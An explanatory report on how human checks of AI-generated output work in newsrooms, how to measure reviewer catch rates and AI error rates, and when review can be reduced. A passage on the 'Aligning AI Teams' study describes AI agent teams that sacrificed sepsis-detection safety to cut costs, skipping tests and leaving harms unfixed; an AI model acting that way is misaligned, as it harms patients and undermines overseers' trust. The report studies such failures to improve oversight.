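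Liability works best when the injured person knows about the error and can afford to pursue it. A defendant has a lawyer and usually a right to see the police report, but most American convictions follow guilty pleas, so no court examines the report closely. A patient with a $350 bill has little reason to hire a lawyer. If patients appealed 5% of 300,000 denials, nobody would look again at the other 285,000. A patient whose allergy is missing from a note may find out only when another doctor prescribes the wrong medicine, or may never find out.

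Telling people about the system does not necessarily help them either. Randall Rentsch, one of the two remaining plaintiffs, received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx. He says he learned what it meant only when he read ProPublica's article in 2023, and by then it was too late for some of his claims.

Human review seems to have survived best where the reviewer had another reason to do the work. A doctor who answers a patient has to think about the question anyway and will probably see that patient again. King County's prosecutors would have to defend a bad report in court. Cigna's medical directors, by contrast, never met the patients, and the company sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

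## What keeps a human check working, and when can it safely be dropped?

A doctor answering her own patient already knows much of what she needs to check a draft reply. Some Norwegian newsrooms rely on the same kind of knowledge when they have a person look at everything AI writes for them. Other editors would focus on items where an error could do serious harm, and read fewer of the rest once tests show that the software is reliable. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that requiring a human check protects anyone unless somebody has shown that the check works.

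### Reading every item

VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes roughly 200 new articles a day, and an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, reports that a second model checks the suggestions first. In October it rejected about one in six across all newsrooms using the system. A journalist then checks what remains, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

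A few suggested lines take little time to check. Staff at the regional daily *Bergens Tidende* have more to read, because AI writes a short version of each finished story. The paper's development editor estimates that the reporter who wrote the story can check the short version in a few seconds to two minutes, and that an editor then needs another minute or two. Writing it by hand takes the reporter three to five minutes. The newspaper publishes 15 to 20 stories of its own a day, so even the slowest checks would total only 80 minutes a day across the whole staff.

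The best argument for having a person read every item is that nobody has to predict which ones are dangerous. The false report that a brewery in Boise was closing appeared in a routine list, which few editors would have considered high-risk. A rule without exceptions is also hard to weaken without anyone noticing, because every unread item breaks it.

The evidence that the Norwegian checks work is thin. Trattner, whose research centre gets money from both *Bergens Tidende* and VG's owner, found that none of the newsrooms had measured the cost of checking. The *Bergens Tidende* editor thinks one short version in ten needs a fix, mostly for grammar or a missing main point, and knows of no critical mistake that was published. Other Norwegian newspapers may be less careful. *Opplever ofte at ingen i redaksjonen vet* (Silvola, 2026) reports that Håvard Wannebo, who advises these newspapers on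 AI, believes local newsrooms know their own AI guidelines least well.

Cleveland.com, the website of the Ohio newspaper *The Plain Dealer*, promises a human check on whole articles. Reporters send their notes and quotations to an editor, who uses AI to turn them into a draft, checks the draft and returns it to the reporter for a final review. About six weeks after this process began, the editor's supervisor said that AI was most likely to get quotations wrong but that no error had reached publication, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026).

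Some of the staff disagree. One told The Washington Post that the AI stories had minimal guardrails, despite claims of thorough editing and fact-checking. The Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (2026) also reports that reporters covering three suburban counties must file four stories a day with AI's help. Chris Quinn, the editor, replied that a reporter and an editor review every AI draft. Kaitlin Durbin found her byline on a story she had never seen, but that doesn't prove the story went unreviewed, because somebody else may have reviewed it. Quinn could settle the dispute by testing his reviewers and publishing the results.

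### Reading by risk

An editor who reads everything has less time for the items that could hurt someone. In the earlier example of 1,000 items with 50 serious errors, editors caught 8 of the errors by carefully reading a random fifth of the items and 10 by skimming everything. If the riskiest fifth contained 30 of the errors and editors carefully read that instead, they would catch 24 at the same 80% catch rate.

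*Fjell-Ljom*, a small newspaper in the Norwegian mountain town of Røros, works roughly this way. Its editors tried AI on hundreds of items from January 2026, as Vold (2026) describes in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*. When they asked the model to summarise meeting minutes that contained no quotations, it several times returned quotations anyway. The problem shrank after they added a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer. A person makes the final decision wherever a task needs journalistic judgement or an error would have serious consequences. The newspaper prefers fixed rules to generative AI for any task that rules can handle.

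Checking can also waste money. In one of Lijo's experiments, a cheap AI model wrote briefs containing figures from company filings, and a stronger model reviewed them. The cheap model made no errors in 140 briefs. Lijo compared costs on 20 of these. The reviewer checked every line of the 20 and corrected nothing, and using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger one write the briefs alone.

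Somebody has to measure the error rate, but a publisher that wants to save money has a reason to accept a figure that is too low. AP read every earnings story for a quarter before it ended the checks, but never published the error rate it found. *Fjell-Ljom*'s editors admit they have no fixed set of tests to repeat when they change the model or its instructions.

### When a required check protects the system

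Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policy documents that rely on people to oversee government software. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Others call for human discretion or "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defines "meaningful".

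Green argues that even a conscientious overseer usually cannot provide the promised protection. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges override software that predicts whether a defendant is dangerous, but often to detain people it had recommended releasing. Explaining how the software works can make people trust it more, even when it is wrong.

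A human review requirement that does not work may still do harm, because it reassures the public and shifts blame. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that agencies should improve or stop using software that people must constantly correct. He would require agencies to provide evidence that their oversight works, and let the public review that evidence, before they adopt a system.

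Publishers can shift blame in the same way. When *The New York Times* corrected the invented Poilievre quotation, it wrote in a note reproduced by Tobitt that "the reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned." That is true, but readers also needed to know whether the newspaper had ever tested how often its reporters catch such errors.

Green's evidence about human ability applies less well to publishing because an editor, unlike a judge or the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, can often look up the right answer. Green's demand for proof applies as much to newspapers as to government agencies, and none of the publishers in these cases has met it.

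### Do people and AI do better together?

Experiments on people working with AI give Green some support. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 studies. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them brought gains where people were better than the AI, and losses where the AI was better.

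The same researchers repeated the study for generative AI in October 2026, this time with AI agents doing most of the searching and analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so their average result would rank around the 70th percentile of unaided work. But only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That is about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results.

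These averages do not mean that a publisher should remove its editors, because the experiments cover many kinds of task and few closely resemble newsroom checks. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests giving software the checks it does well, such as matching every number to the source, and leaving people to judge what the text omits or implies.

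### What a clean sample proves

A publisher that wants to read less needs to know how many errors the software makes. If a share p of all items contains a serious error, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − p)^n. A clean sample rules out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would have produced such a result less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore where:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

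So 300 clean items show only that the error rate is below about 1%. They do not show that it is zero.

This assumes the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a fraction d of errors, each item reveals an error with probability p × d, and the limit rises to 3 ÷ (n × d).

| Clean items | Limit with perfect reviewers | With a catch rate of 80% | With a catch rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3.75% | 15% |
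| 300 | 1% | 1.25% | 5% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.63% | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.5% |

To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, reviewers need to check about 3,000 items without finding an error if they catch every error, or 3,750 if they catch 80%. Finding one error in a sample of n items raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, assuming perfect reviewers.

A publisher can easily fool itself with these figures. Software with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of producing 300 clean items in a row. If a manager tests up to ten separate batches of 300 and stops at the first clean one, the chance of finding one is about 40%. To avoid this, the manager has to choose the batch before seeing the results.

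The result also applies only to the system and the kind of material in the sample. If a supplier updates its model, the publisher has to check a new sample. *Fjell-Ljom* avoids surprise updates by running its model on its own computer, where it changes only when the newspaper changes it. A sample of ordinary items is weak evidence of how the system handles rare events like Netflix's stock split.

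How low the error rate should be depends on the harm. In the earlier cost model, a check costs k and an error causes a loss L. If L includes the harm to readers, a check is worth its cost until p falls to k ÷ (d × L). A clean sample can show that p is below this level when:

3 ÷ (n × d) ≤ k ÷ (d × L), so n ≥ 3 × L ÷ k

The catch rate doesn't affect how many clean items the publisher needs, because better reviewers make each check more valuable but also make a clean sample more convincing. With a $5 check and a $1,000 loss, the publisher needs 600 clean items, which cost $3,000 to read. If the average loss were $50,000, perhaps because the items accuse people of crimes, it would need 30,000. Few publishers could collect that many before the software changed, so they should keep reading such items.

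The formula can mislead a publisher whose reviewers catch almost nothing. Their check is not worth its cost, so the formula correctly favors dropping it, but the software may still be full of errors. The publisher has to measure the catch rate before it can tell whether the software is good or the reviewing is bad.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that a supervisor deliberately puts into the review queue. Airports have used the idea for years because real threats are too rare to show how well a baggage screener works. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that well under 1% of images contain a target in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Airport security software adds pictures of guns and bombs to the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have spotted one.

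*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of planted threats. At many airports, EU rules bar screeners who score below a minimum from the job until they have retrained and passed a test. No publisher in these cases has anything similar.

An editor can also use seeded errors to estimate how many real errors her reviewers miss, which she can't learn just by counting the ones they find. If they find 10 real errors in a month and catch 80% of the seeded ones, there were probably about 12 or 13 real errors in all.

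The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Screeners thought 34% of the planted images showed the threat in an odd position or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. People who learn to spot such pictures may score well without getting better at finding bombs. The conspicuous errors that police departments can plant with Draft One have the same weakness. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test that put 100 errors into research papers. AI reviewers found the first set too easily, so the test needed subtler errors, some made by deleting a sentence that readers would need.

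Seeded errors are better supported as a way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes than as a way to help them catch more. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that researchers tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including having them answer more slowly and work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also produced more false alarms. In a breast-screening experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, however, describes a benefit from planted targets spread through the task. A newsroom also has to make sure it cannot publish a planted error that everyone misses.

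### Other safeguards

A limit on items per reviewer prevents extreme workloads, such as 52 articles in a day. But the experiments on slower answers suggest that extra time alone does not help people find more errors. Looking up figures did help an AI reviewer that Lijo tested. It caught 32% of the planted errors when it could look up one of the nine figures in a brief, 48% with three lookups, and all of them with nine. People may behave differently, but an editor who opens no sources is unlikely to catch more errors by spending longer on the draft.

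Logs readily show when a check could not have happened, as with Cigna's 1.2-second reviews, but they are poor evidence that a check was careful. A distracted reviewer may be slow, and a doctor may edit a message but leave its error in. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a more useful log for companies that use AI in research. It would record what kind of review each output had, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the output contained and when they were found. A newsroom that kept such a log could see what share of its known errors were found only after publication.

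A reviewer also needs the authority to stop publication. Without it, an editor who spots an invented book in a bought-in supplement can only complain. Green's judges had plenty of authority, but authority does not help anyone notice an error.

No experiment seems to have tested whether a newsroom keeps human review longer if one named person must approve any cut to it. The case for requiring approval comes from failures at several publishers, where review shrank without anyone deciding that it should, or each department thought another was responsible. Requiring a signature would at least make someone look at the error rate before cutting review, though it would not prevent a bad decision.

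A publisher that drops review also needs people who can resume it, and their skill may fade. In a study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, caution that changes in patients or effort could explain part of the drop. They suggest a remedy from nuclear power, where an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning.

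Public correction records are the weakest protection before publication, because they contain only errors that somebody noticed. They are more useful when they include the cause of each error. The Danish newspaper *Berlingske* removed seven paragraphs with fabricated material in May 2026, and its editor admitted that nobody had followed the rule that a journalist must process AI output. Readers could learn from this admission that the check had failed, not just that a quotation was wrong.

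### Can AI check AI?

AI reviewers are cheap and do not get tired. In Lijo's main test, the AI reviewer corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, but sometimes it did not look. Reviewers that Lijo misled about the error rate let wrong figures into 17.5% of briefs even when told to treat the claimed record as unverified. Invented quotations also got past the AI checker for The Washington Post's podcast.

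Adding more AI checkers may not help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine running on the same model. One task was to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs down, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both.

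The teams mostly gave up more safety than single agents did to save money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the teams' programs caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it if they did notice. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

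Srinivasan and colleagues then tried ways to close it. In some teams, a reviewer had to approve every part of the program, but this did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the finished program's safety, with permission to change any part of it, and to give every agent a written safety standard.

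In a second task, closer to publishing, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, which had to attract readers but avoid misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety, by 3 to 17 points, though shared responsibility explained less of the difference. All the models came from one company, and none of the tasks involved comparing an article with its sources. Still, the agents behaved much like the people involved in the *Chicago Sun-Times* supplement, each of whom left the reading to someone else.

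An AI checker works well as a filter before a human reviewer, as at VG. If the AI catches 80% of 50 errors, 10 remain. An editor who relaxes and catches only 40% of those leaves 6, still fewer than the 10 she would leave by working carefully without the AI. The danger comes later, when the publisher stops keeping capable editors. In Gan and Gan's mathematical model, an organisation with an excellent automatic checker finds 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails. An organisation with a mediocre checker keeps its staff in practice and finds 75% when the checker first fails. These figures come from invented inputs, but a publisher can test how well its own editors would cope by planting a few errors and switching off the AI checker for them.

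AI could replace the human reader of routine items if the whole system passed the same test as any other software. People would have to run that test, because a language model checking another may miss the same errors.

### A worked rule

A hypothetical regional publisher uses a language model to write 250 summaries a week of planning documents from local councils. Fifty involve allegations, public safety or disputes between named residents, and an editor always reads those. The other 200 cover things like shop signs and garage extensions. Checking one of these takes ten minutes and costs $5, so checking all 200 takes about 33 hours a week. A serious error costs readers $1,000 on average.

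The publisher allows only its managing editor to reduce this review. For three months, her staff read everything. She plants 100 errors in copies of real summaries, including changed dates and invented or missing objections, and the publishing software blocks the copies from going out. She also counts false alarms, so that nobody can get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The editors find 88 of the 100 errors. Allowing for luck, their true catch rate is probably at least 81%, and she uses 80%. If the rate were much lower, she would have to fix the review before she could judge the software.

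Before the trial starts, she decides that its last 600 routine summaries will be the test and that nobody may change the software during the trial. The software passes if the editors find no serious error in those summaries, which would mean its error rate is probably below 0.63%, the level at which checking stops being worth its cost. Software with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass only 62% of the time, and software at 0.63% would pass about 5% of the time. After two failures in a row, full review stays for the rest of the year, so that she cannot repeat the test until the software passes by luck.

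If the software passes, the editors read 50 randomly chosen routine summaries a week instead of 200, and she keeps planting errors. A simple program also sends them any summary that contains a name, number or quotation missing from the source document. The publisher saves up to 25 hours, or $750, a week. At an error rate of 0.1%, readers lose about $120 a week from errors the editors would have caught.

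The weekly sample then has to reveal whether the software gets worse:

| New error rate | Chance of finding an error within a week | Within four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no change) | 4% | 15% |
| 1% | 33% | 80% |
| 5% | 87% | Over 99% |

A big deterioration shows up almost at once, but a moderate one could go unnoticed for a month. The managing editor therefore does not rely on the sample alone. Full review returns the same day if any of these things happens:

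- The sample or a reader reveals a serious error.
- The supplier changes the model, or a council changes the form of its documents.
- The editors catch fewer than 80% of the latest 50 planted errors.
- Nobody reads the sample for a week.

Full review continues until she knows the cause and another 600 summaries have passed. Even if the error rate stays at 0.1%, the sample will trigger full review about twice a year. Each time, the publisher loses at least three weeks of savings, or $2,250 of the about $39,000 it saves a year.

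Her permission to skip review expires after twelve months unless she renews it with new test results. In each public correction, the publisher states whether a person read the summary before publication. Every editor on the rota reads some summaries each month to stay in practice. The publisher must always be able to find the extra 25 hours of trained editing time within a day. If it lays off the people who could do that work, it must stop publishing the summaries until it has replacements.
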